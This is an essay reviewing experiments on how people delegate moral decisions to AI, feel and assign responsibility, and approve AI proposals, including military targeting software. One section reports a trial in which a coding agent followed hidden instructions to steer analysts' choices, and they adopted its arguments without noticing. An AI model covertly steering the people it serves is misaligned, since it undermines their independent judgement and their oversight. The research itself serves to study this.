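Participants in the first experiment explained their decisions in their own words. Of the 400 people who could delegate to an AI, 68 did so, and about 13 of them said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 400 who could delegate to another participant, 27 did so, and 12 gave that reason. These numbers are almost the same, but 30 people said the AI would make a better decision, while only one said this of the other participant.

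Hüholt and Szech suspect that this confidence in the AI was partly an excuse. In the second experiment, they asked everyone to rate from 1 to 5 how well AI can make such decisions. People who could delegate only to a human gave it 2.47, whether or not the donation was real. Those who could delegate to the AI gave it 2.63 when the donation was hypothetical and 2.81 when it was real. The groups were assigned at random, so they should have started with the same opinion of AI. People's opinion of AI apparently rose when it gave them an excuse to delegate.

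The rise was small, and even the most favourable group rated AI below the midpoint of the scale. Participants also gave their ratings after deciding whether to delegate, so they may have rated AI more highly to justify a choice they had already made. Some of the confidence was reasonable, because a participant who knows little about malaria or vitamin A might expect software to know more, but has no reason to expect that of a random stranger. The AI was actually a neural network trained on other participants' choices, so it had no special insight. Offering a doctor or a charity expert as the human delegate would show how much of the AI's appeal comes from its supposed expertise.

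People who delegated the decision reported feeling less responsible than those who decided for themselves, by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale, and by a further quarter of a point if they delegated to the AI. This fits the idea that delegating relieves people of responsibility, but people who never wanted the responsibility may be more likely to delegate. Of those who found the decision very difficult, 41% delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy, so the people who delegated were not simply indifferent to the children.

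There is good evidence that people hand a moral choice to an AI more readily than to a stranger, and moderate evidence that they do so partly because it relieves them of responsibility. None of this evidence shows selfishness, because both donations helped sick children and the participants kept nothing.

### Don't people dislike machines making moral decisions?

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to rely on software, even when it outperforms a human. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term in 2015, and later researchers found the aversion especially strong in moral matters. In 2018 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. People objected because they thought a machine could not fully think or feel.

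Much of this research asks people to judge a hypothetical case from outside. Someone can object to a computer deciding who gets a kidney without facing any consequences, but they might see it differently if they had to choose between two patients themselves. Freisinger and Schneider found a similar split in 2024 with a fictional decision about layoffs. The people affected tended to want a human to decide, while those who chose to have an AI decide said in interviews that they mainly wanted to be rid of the burden.

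An experiment by Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl is harder to explain away, because its participants made real decisions that affected someone else's money. They could delegate either to a person or to a computer that reproduced how people had behaved in an earlier round, and 73% picked the person. But they chose between the two directly and knew the computer would behave just like a human, whereas Hüholt and Szech offered each participant only one delegate and left them to guess what the AI could do. Gogoll and Uhl's study also dates from 2016, years before most people had used a chatbot, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a current system.

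The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. When Hüholt and Szech offered people an AI to delegate to, more than 70% still made the decision themselves. Someone can think AI is bad at moral decisions and prefer that humans make them, yet still find it easier to delegate one to an AI than to a stranger.

People's reactions also depend on the kind of moral task the AI performs. Across five studies, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, found that people rated an AI more favourably than a human when its job was to uphold existing rules. Participants assumed that a machine had no hidden motives, such as taking a bribe or protecting a friend. By this logic, tenants might accept software that applies one published rent policy to everybody, but object if it decides which of them deserves more time to pay. Using software to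 apply a published policy would also give a landlord a more respectable reason to delegate the task.

### Keeping more of ten dollars

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), Tontrup and Sprigman tested whether an AI makes it easier to be selfish. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could involve ChatGPT in the decision, in which case it carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% of participants still did so, and they gave the recipient significantly less.

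In a control condition, a simple computer program replaced ChatGPT and followed the same procedure. The program put the same distance between giver and recipient, but nobody would think of it as an agent that could share the blame. This comparison is close to a direct test of whether people do more harm through a machine they see as a decision-maker than through one they see as a tool, as Bandura's theory implies. People who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it, which is consistent with the theory.

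Participants chose for themselves whether to use ChatGPT, and Tontrup and Sprigman found that those with prosocial attitudes, who would normally give more, were significantly more likely to involve it. Economists had suspected the same of people who use human go-betweens. Their finding answers the objection that ChatGPT users might have given less only because stingy people were drawn to it.

That answer weakens the objection but does not eliminate it, because prosocial people differ in how much they would give. Suppose 50 prosocial people and 50 others take part. Of the prosocial people, 25 would give $5 and 25 would give $1. Of the others, 40 would give $2 and 10 would give $1. Suppose also that the 35 people who mean to give $1 are embarrassed and let ChatGPT handle it, and nobody else does.

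Average gift through ChatGPT: 35 × $1 ÷ 35 = $1.00

Average gift without ChatGPT: (25 × $5 + 40 × $2) ÷ 65 = $3.15

In this example, half the prosocial people used ChatGPT, compared with a fifth of the others. Its users gave far less than non-users, even though ChatGPT did not change how much anyone gave. The control condition does not rule out this possibility either, if an embarrassed person would choose ChatGPT but see no point in choosing a plain program.

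A safer test would compare everyone who had the option of using ChatGPT, whether or not they used it, with everyone who didn't have the option. It would need many participants. If 35% used ChatGPT and gave a dollar less because of it, the average gift in the whole group would fall by only 35 cents. Detecting that reliably would take about 500 people in each group if gifts typically varied by about two dollars around the average.

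If the effect is real, it changes people most when their scruples had been protecting others. A landlord who hates asking a poor family for more money might find it bearable to ask through an AI agent, while a ruthless landlord has no guilty conscience for the AI to ease.

### Sharing a decision with a computer

Earlier experiments on the same question found less of an effect. In *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had participants choose between keeping 12 euros while a recipient got 2, and splitting the money equally so that each got 10. Some participants decided alone. Others decided with another person or a computer, and the unequal split took effect only if both partners chose it. The computer chose selfishly as often as people had in earlier sessions, and participants knew this. A passive player received the computer's share, so the selfish choice also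 benefited someone else in both kinds of partnership.

People chose selfishly most often with a human partner, less often with a computer and least often alone, but all these differences could be due to chance. Kirchkamp and Strobel had about 61 people choosing in each group, so they could have missed a moderate effect. In 2007, Dana, Weber and Kuang reported a much larger effect for human partners. In their study, 65% of people chose selfishly with a partner and 26% did so alone, but each group had only about 20 people.

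On a scale from 0 to 100, people felt 14 points less responsible for an unequal split when they shared the decision with a person than when they made it alone, and about 16 points less when they shared it with a computer. The guilt they expected to feel did not differ reliably between any of the groups.

People paired with a computer do not seem to have shifted their responsibility onto it, because they held it about 15 points less responsible than people paired with a human held their partner. A simpler explanation for why they felt less responsible is that they had less influence. A person deciding alone could impose the unequal split, while a person with a partner needed the partner to agree. Feeling less responsible was therefore fairly accurate, whether the partner was a human or a computer.

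A newer experiment by Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) supports this explanation. People made choices that trained an algorithm, and the researchers varied how much each person's choices counted. When their choices counted for less, people chose more selfishly, and the resulting algorithm favoured selfish decisions. Changes in the payoffs did not explain this. An AI trained on thousands of people's decisions could therefore be more selfish than most of those people would be if each decided alone.

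### Programming a car to be considerate

Some experiments found that people behave better when they act through a machine. In 2019 Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch published a series of such experiments with 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first, in which 96 Americans played a simulated driving game in groups of four. They chose whether to leave the air conditioning on for their own comfort when their car stopped or turn it off to save energy, which was better for everybody. Half decided at each stop, and half programmed a self-driving car in advance.

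The people who programmed the car turned the air conditioning off more often, however selfish they considered themselves. The pattern persisted in another experiment where participants could change the program at any time. De Melo and his colleagues concluded that programming makes the immediate reward less prominent, so people think more about the wider good. Gratch recalled in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that earlier work on human go-betweens had instead led the team to think AI representatives "might make people more selfish".

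Programming a machine may make people fairer mainly because they have to decide in advance. In a separate study of bargaining, de Melo and colleagues found that people acted more fairly through a programmed agent, but were just as fair when they stated in advance what they would do in every situation, with no agent involved. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, a later experiment on programming vehicles, again found more cooperation when people set the program beforehand.

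Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, studied a case where people have to keep cooperating over time. Six players each started with 40 units of money and put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that they would all lose everything. They would raise exactly 120 if each of them put in 2 every round, but a player could put in less and hope the others would make up the difference.

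Of 12 groups of people playing for themselves, 8 reached the target. When players chose one of five ready-made software agents to play for them, 13 of 15 groups reached it, and when they customised an agent, 7 of 8 did. There were too few groups to conclude much from this. Even with the two kinds of agent combined, a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in five.

About 41% of the agents people programmed themselves paid in more when the rest of the group was falling behind, and only 8% never paid anything. During the game, a player who sees others holding back may do the same out of resentment. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment device, a way for people to bind themselves to a plan they might later be tempted to drop. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes a follow-up experiment in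 which players could revise their programs. These players still aimed for the target and reacted less to a bad first round than people playing for themselves did.

Most players said they would rather play for themselves, although delegation seemed to work. They may have disliked the results, since the gap between winners and losers was wider when agents played. An agent that makes up for other people's shortfalls leaves its owner with less money than the players who held back. Covering a shortfall can also be self-interested, because a player whose group misses the target will probably lose everything. It is therefore little evidence of how the same player would treat a stranger who had nothing to offer in return.

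*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* presents a mathematical model of another weakness of commitment. In the model, people can choose an AI agent that cannot betray a partner, and everyone can see who has one. This lets two well-meaning people trust each other when they would otherwise be too suspicious to cooperate. But selfish people can also see that such an agent will not retaliate, and can exploit its owner. They prosper and become more common until nobody wants the trustworthy agent. Its users may escape this if they can refuse to deal with anyone whose agent is unrestricted, though in some outcomes of the model refusal doesn't protect them.

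### When the other person uses an AI

People may also deal with an AI because the other person has delegated a decision to it. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five short games in pairs for money. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one player, who still received the resulting money.

People treated their partner worse when ChatGPT was deciding for that partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, 49% cooperated, compared with 56% when the partners decided for themselves. The share willing to trust the partner with money fell from 74% to 62%. Some of this may be caution about an unpredictable machine rather than lack of concern for the partner. But people also returned less money when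 ChatGPT had decided to trust them, even though it could no longer affect their payoff. They said they cared less about equality in such cases, even though a real person was losing the money.

Players' behaviour did not reliably depend on whether the partner had chosen to use ChatGPT or it had taken over at random, so they were not punishing people for delegating. Adjusting ChatGPT to the partner's personality did not improve their behaviour either. When players could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as well as they did towards a person. Knowing that a machine was deciding apparently weakened their concern for the human behind it.

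People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the "machine penalty". This penalty may depend on how the machine behaves. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that it disappeared when language models acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically.

Players delegated in 38% of cases when the partner would know and 41% when the partner would not. A tenant who lets a chatbot negotiate the rent may get a worse deal than one who writes in person, if the landlord finds out. If both sides use agents, the landlord could think even less about the tenant, because one agent makes the demand and another answers it.

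### When does deciding in advance help?

Deciding early does not always make people kinder. In the die-roll study, people who wrote exact rules for the software, and so decided in advance, were more likely to cheat than those who reported each roll themselves. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite several studies of negotiation and trading in which people designed agents that bargained more selfishly than people do when they deal with each other directly.

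The difference likely arises because acting in the moment brings temptations in some situations and scruples in others. Deciding early avoids the temptation to stay comfortable in a hot car, or to retaliate against players who are holding out in the common-fund game. It also spares a person reporting die rolls from telling a fresh lie each time, and a landlord from watching the tenant's face at the kitchen table, which removes some of their reasons to hold back. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results better than a general rule that machines make people selfish or generous.

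What people decide in advance also matters. The players with customised agents specified how much to pay and when, so they still had to face the choice, but earlier. A landlord can do the same by instructing an agent never to raise the rent by more than 3% a year for a tenant who has lost a job. That rule would protect the tenant in a month when the landlord's bills are high and a larger increase is tempting. A landlord who just tells the agent to maximise income doesn't have to decide how to treat that tenant.

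People acting through AI are most likely to behave badly when they can gain at someone else's expense, avoid stating the harm, and see the machine as the one that decided. The evidence for the third condition is the weakest because it comes mainly from one experiment in which participants chose whether to use the AI. A stronger test would give everyone the same dilemma and randomly assign them to decide in the moment, write a rule in advance, or give an AI agent a goal.

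## How responsible do people feel when an AI proposes and they approve?

A landlord who doesn't want an AI agent to set rents alone can have it propose each rent and wait for approval. Suppose the agent proposes raising the rent on flat 4 by 150 dollars a month, and the landlord clicks "accept". The landlord keeps formal authority and can refuse, but doesn't have to think of the increase first, as they would if they were giving an exact instruction. They only have to find no reason to object. The agent has already picked the flat, the sum and probably the justification, and the landlord may never learn which other rents it considered.

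Some systems require even less input from the person. Engineers call it "management by consent" when a system waits for approval, and "management by exception" when it goes ahead unless somebody stops it. Under management by exception, a rent increase would go ahead while the landlord was on holiday, because not stopping it counts as approval.

### Automation bias and the moral buffer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's cue instead of finding and weighing the evidence. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s. The bias leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice although they have better information in front of them. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched the gauges of a simulated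 cockpit. When an automated aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges.

In articles from 2004 and 2006, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued that the interface of a weapon system can act as a "moral buffer", which lets operators distance themselves ethically from their actions because they feel that the machine made the decision. She drew on Milgram and thought the danger was greatest when operators see the computer as a legitimate authority. Her articles warned designers about this but offered little direct evidence that operators feel this way. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) raises the same concern about medical and navigation software, whose users may excuse a bad outcome by saying that "the system decided".

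Automation bias (failing to check the software's proposals) and a moral buffer (feeling less responsible for the result) can each occur without the other. A landlord who trusts the software may approve every proposal unread and still feel fully responsible for the rents. Another may read each proposal closely and see that a family will have to leave, but approve it anyway and think of it as the software's decision.

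Examples of people failing to check what they approve are easy to find. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that a second program would screen the commands instead from 14 August 2026. A Chinese news report on the change, 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, gives the company's reasons, including that users had approved 97% of permission requests. They had rejected 39% of the plans that Claude submitted, so they could say no when they had a whole proposal to read.

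Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The screening program blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was defending a change to its product, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. Still, the decline is what one would expect if approving becomes a habit. None of these figures measures how responsible the testers would have felt if the command had done damage.

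### One option or six

Faas and colleagues asked about responsibility directly. They recruited 274 people online, who each watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone that was supposedly flying itself. Partway through each video, something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI greyed out none, two, four or five of the actions as unsafe. In the first nine flights, it always left the right action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone saw at least one crash. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how morally responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

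The participants' ratings of themselves measure felt responsibility, and their ratings of the AI and the developer measure attributed responsibility. The participants had a stake in these attributions, and no outside observer judged anyone. People with only one available action felt less responsible than the others. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. People with two options felt as responsible as people with six.

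People therefore felt less responsible only when all they could do was approve or refuse a single proposal. On this evidence, a landlord who chooses between two proposed rents might feel as responsible as one who sets the rent unaided. The one-option group refused in only 22 of about 700 decisions, and refusing could not save the drone.

The final crash makes these feelings harder to assess. Nobody could have prevented it, whether they had one option or six, but those with more options didn't know that. They felt responsible because they seemed to have had a choice. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices" that keep overseers feeling responsible for outcomes they could not change. Such an overseer is close to what some scholars call a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

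It is less clear whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. The paper's summary reports no change in ratings of the AI's responsibility, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups. The paper doesn't state which group rated the AI as more responsible. Cummings's theory predicts that it would be the one-option group. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between any of the groups.

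### A coin flip decides the analysis

Experts might do better than online volunteers, since they have their own views to compare with the machine's. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial of this with 50 professional analysts who specialise in working out cause and effect from data. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative and to recommend whether to expand or end it.

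*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices in the work on which competent analysts could disagree. For example, the analyst had to decide whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, and whether to count every farm equally or weight farms by production. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it.

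On the four analytical choices, the analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time. Chance alone would produce 50%, because the agent's option was set by a coin flip and would often match what the analyst already preferred. If some choices simply followed the agent, and the rest were unaffected and matched it half the time, then about 72% of choices followed the agent.

Followed the agent + half of the rest = 86%

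72% + (28% ÷ 2) = 86%

So the coin flip decided about seven in ten choices. The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent can largely determine the conclusion by steering the intermediate steps, without arguing for that conclusion.

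When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Slightly more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, adds that nobody suspected the agent's views had been assigned, and that analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

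Many analysts may have had no view for the agent to change. The agent usually stated its preference first, and in 39% of the choices the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. The trial data don't show which analysts found the agent's arguments convincing and which just went along. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error, and the usual tests of automation bias would miss this kind of influence because they count mistakes.

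The effect may be weaker elsewhere, because the researchers had told the agent to take sides, the analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience. But an agent with no assigned view made the same five choices in 91% of test runs. So in ordinary use, everyone who consults it may be nudged the same way, whereas the coin flips at least nudged different analysts in different directions.

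The trial shows a lot about influence but little about responsibility, because its question was about authorship (whose recommendation this was) and the answer harmed nobody. As far as it goes, the evidence points to the opposite of a moral buffer. A person with a moral buffer says that the machine decided, whereas these analysts mostly left the machine out. They may sincerely not have noticed its influence. In an experiment described in The Transmitter, manipulated asking prices swayed estate agents' house valuations as much as students', but the agents largely denied it, while the students admitted it.

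Analysts might also remember the AI's part differently if the recommendation had bankrupted the farmers. People who claim a good report as their own work have an obvious motive to share the blame for a bad one. A repeat of the trial could tell half the analysts that their advice had done serious harm, then ask everyone how responsible they felt. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The trial undermines that assumption, but an analyst who wrongly believes it may feel more responsible than the facts warrant.

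### Advice on whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave approvers a graver decision, though a simulated one. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw a rapid series of eight aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, after which they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot also told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

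| Result | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to kill or spare reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot disagreed with them, people in the online experiment did worse than chance. How human the machine seemed made little difference. People changed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed, and 65.1% when the disagreement came from a plain machine that used only a text box.

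The study by Holbrook and colleagues is strong evidence that people defer to a robot, but weak evidence that they lose restraint about killing. Participants were unsure of what they had seen, received no feedback, and thought the robot was better at the task than they were, so changing an answer was a reasonable way to avoid killing the wrong people. They were also less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, so they still cared who would die. The study measured confidence rather than responsibility. People who deferred to the robot in the laboratory were no more confident afterwards, which suggests they did not feel that the robot had settled the matter.

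Salatino, Caspar and colleagues measured responsibility in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*. Cadets playing drone operators weighed the enemies present against the risk of collateral damage, working with two AIs that behaved differently. These morally difficult trials alternated with trials without that conflict. The AI's behaviour influenced what the cadets decided, and they reported less responsibility with either AI. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing Cummings's moral buffer, because the cadets kept the final decision and still felt less responsible for it.

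The cadets' time estimates nonetheless indicated more agency in the morally difficult trials. Perhaps a hard choice makes people more aware that they are acting, while an adviser makes them think someone else shares the blame. The cadets' reports may also have been accurate, since an adviser who changes your decision has contributed to it. Faas and colleagues' participants felt just as responsible choosing from two options as from six, so an AI's involvement doesn't always reduce felt responsibility. An AI that recommends an attack gives the person a reason to act, whereas one that removes bad options leaves the person to find a reason.

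In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a military field study, soldiers who received ethical advice from a robot often questioned its standing to give any. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Those who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. The analysts in Anthropic's trial also gave reasons as their own, but those reasons often came from the agent. People may reject a machine's authority on right and wrong but trust it to judge whether the figure in the picture is a soldier, which can determine who is killed.

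### Twenty seconds a target

Armies already use software that recommends targets. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call reported on one such system, Lavender. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, all of whom had served in the war that began in October 2023, said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The Guardian, which saw the officers' accounts before publication, also reported them.

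According to these accounts, intelligence staff checked a sample of Lavender's results early in the war and found them about 90% accurate, and the army then approved the system for wide use. Reviewers then often did little more than confirm that the person was a man, because Hamas's military wing has no women. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and "had zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

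If the figures are right, a 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 were wrongly marked. Checking only that a target is male would catch only the women among them. A reviewer who followed that procedure perfectly would still approve an attack on a policeman, a male aid worker or a man with a militant's old telephone.

The Israeli military disputes the central claim. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. Both sides could be partly right, since officers under pressure can neglect a rule. No published record of the reviews shows how long they took or how many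 targets the reviewers rejected.

The Israeli military has been more open about the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other sites as targets. In November 2023 the military's website said the aim was a complete match between the system's recommendation and a person's own identification. Such a match would be a good sign if the person had examined the evidence before seeing the recommendation, but not if they had started from the recommendation, as Anthropic's analysts mostly did.

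The United States uses a system called Maven, which picks out possible targets in images and other data. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that it had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said that people checked its output at every step, and that in a separate trial, software for recommending attack plans had often produced worse plans than people did. Later that year Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher, reported that one Army corps wanted to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, with about 20 people doing work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, they would have 72 seconds for each one. Many would be easy, such as dismissing a lorry that the software had taken for a rocket launcher. But 22 of the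 drone crew members whom Campo interviewed had delayed or refused a strike because something felt wrong, and they often had hours or days to notice it.

One of the officers who spoke about Lavender said that everyone in his unit had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October, but "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This sounds like a moral buffer. He also said that he trusted a statistical system more than a grieving soldier, which a person can sincerely believe without trying to escape responsibility. We can't tell from one anonymous recollection which mattered more, or whether he would have refused any target that he approved.

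### Does it help to make approvers accountable?

One possible remedy when approvers check too little is to hold them accountable for what they approve. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with the simulated cockpit. They told some students that they would later have to justify either their overall performance or one aspect of it. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who were not accountable. Those accountable for something else, such as speed, did not improve. An army or a landlord that holds reviewers accountable for how many cases they clear should therefore not expect them to check more carefully.

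Telling people that they were accountable worked less well with professionals. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 25 airline pilots flew a simulator whose automation sometimes failed, and telling them this made no difference. Professional pilots presumably already have a sense of duty, so an experimenter's reminder would add little. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. This is one of the few results that connect felt responsibility with what approvers do. It doesn't prove that the feeling made them careful, because careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

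A 2023 hiring experiment by Cordula Kupfer and colleagues also found that reminding people of their responsibility did little. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI's recommendations. The researchers warned some of them that the system could make mistakes and told others that they were responsible for the decision. The warning led people to check the applicants' details more thoroughly, but the statement about responsibility did not. On this evidence, an on-screen statement that the user is responsible does not protect applicants, though it may help the company in court.

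These results probably differ because Skitka's students expected to have to explain themselves, whereas Kupfer's participants only read that they were responsible. In a 1999 review of research on accountability in general, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it improves thinking only when people know before they decide that they will have to justify how they reached the decision, to an audience whose views they don't know. When people know what the audience wants, they tend to go along with it, so having to answer to a commander who is pressing for more targets may not make an officer think more carefully.

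A second approver is not a reliable safeguard either. In another study, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two people watching the simulated cockpit together made about as many automation errors as one person alone. Each person may have relied on the other as well as on the machine.

Asking people to form a view before they see the AI's proposal may do more than asking them to sign off on it. Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents ask for the expert's view before giving their own, or make the best case for each option. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the machine's advice appears. A landlord could write down a rent for flat 4, with a reason, before seeing the agent's figure. If the two figures differ by 150 dollars, the landlord has to decide which reason is better, and can no longer raise the rent just by failing to object. This takes time, and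 a reviewer who has 20 seconds will not form an independent judgement under any form of accountability.

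## Do others blame people less for harm done through AI?

The blame people expect can change what they do even when they feel just as responsible. A landlord might feel fully responsible for a rent increase that an AI agent proposed and still prefer to use the agent, because tenants may be less angry with someone who acted through software. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, people delegated to someone else far more often when they could be punished. People would have the same reason to delegate to machines if observers blamed them less for harm done that way.

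### When the delegate gets it wrong

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested this with 149 people at a German university. Each participant had five minutes to solve ten picture puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. For about half of them the delegate was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The researchers then drew one of the ten puzzles at random. If the answer that counted was right, a third person earned extra money, but the chooser gained nothing either way.

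The third person could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to 40 points, with ten points worth one euro. They decided this in advance for each possible case, without knowing what the chooser had done. These are the average adjustments when the answer was wrong.

| Whose answer was wrong | Delegate was a person | Delegate was a machine |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser's own | +7.29 | +8.53 |
| The delegate's | +8.26 | +12.96 |

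Even people who failed received a bonus on average, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller bonus. Choosers got 4.43 points more when a machine had failed than when they had failed themselves. With a human delegate, the difference was 0.97 points, which could easily be chance. When the answer was right, delegating to a machine or a human made no reliable difference to the chooser's bonus.

Feier and colleagues conclude that machines deflect punishment where people do not. However, they tested the effect of machines and the effect of people separately, without testing whether the two effects differ. A rough calculation from their published results suggests that a gap this large between them would appear by chance about one time in five. The experiment is moderate evidence that people are lenient about a machine's mistakes, but weak evidence that a machine deflects punishment better than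 a person does.

The choosers took little advantage of this leniency. Of those who could use the machine, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could use a person, and the difference could be due to chance. People delegated mainly when they thought they had made many errors themselves, which was considerate. They may not have foreseen that observers would judge them more leniently. They also had no selfish choice to hide, unlike a landlord who profits from the rent.

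The philosopher John Danaher has suggested that people want to punish someone when they see harm, but have no suitable target when a machine causes it. He called this a "retribution gap", and one worry is that people will then punish a scapegoat. The third person in this experiment could not punish the algorithm, yet did not punish the chooser in its place. Losing a bonus of a few euros is a mild harm, though, and people may look harder for someone to blame after a death.

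### Choosing a machine over a person

An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In Gogoll and Uhl's *Rage against the machine* (2018), most of the 264 students chose a person over a computer for a task that earned money for someone else. Impartial observers could then reward or punish them for that choice. According to Kirchkamp and Strobel, the observers gave larger rewards to those who had chosen a person, whatever the outcome. Neither distrust of the algorithm nor doubts about its usefulness explained the preference for a person.

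The two results can both hold because they concern different questions. Gogoll and Uhl's delegators could have chosen a person but did not, so observers could object to the choice itself. Feier and colleagues' delegators had only one kind of delegate, and the third person compared a machine's mistake with the delegator's own. A tenant may think badly of a landlord for replacing an experienced letting agent with software, but be less angry about a mistaken demand for money if the software made the mistake than if the landlord did.

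Research has found that using automated aids can make observers judge doctors more harshly or less harshly. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of experiments on how people interact with machines, discusses studies in which observers thought doctors less qualified if they relied on automated decision support, but not if they consulted human colleagues. In another study, observers found a doctor less at fault for a bad decision if the doctor had followed an automated aid's recommendation. Doctors therefore have a reason to avoid these aids if they worry about their day-to-day reputation, but a reason to use them if they worry about lawsuits.

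What observers compare an AI agent with probably depends on what it replaced. Tenants may treat the agent as an excuse if their landlord used to set the rents personally. If the landlord dismissed an employee and used the agent instead, they compare it with that employee.

### Following selfish advice

People who ask an AI for advice still make the decision themselves, so observers have less reason to excuse them. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, first had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while 40 went to a carbon-offset charity. Some had read advice from GPT-4 or another person recommending one of the options. Then a representative sample of 633 Americans judged such choices. For each choice, they could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points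 for every point spent.

| What the selfish decision-maker had read | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Selfish advice from an AI | 4.33 |
| Selfish advice from a person | 4.35 |
| Generous advice from an AI | 6.03 |
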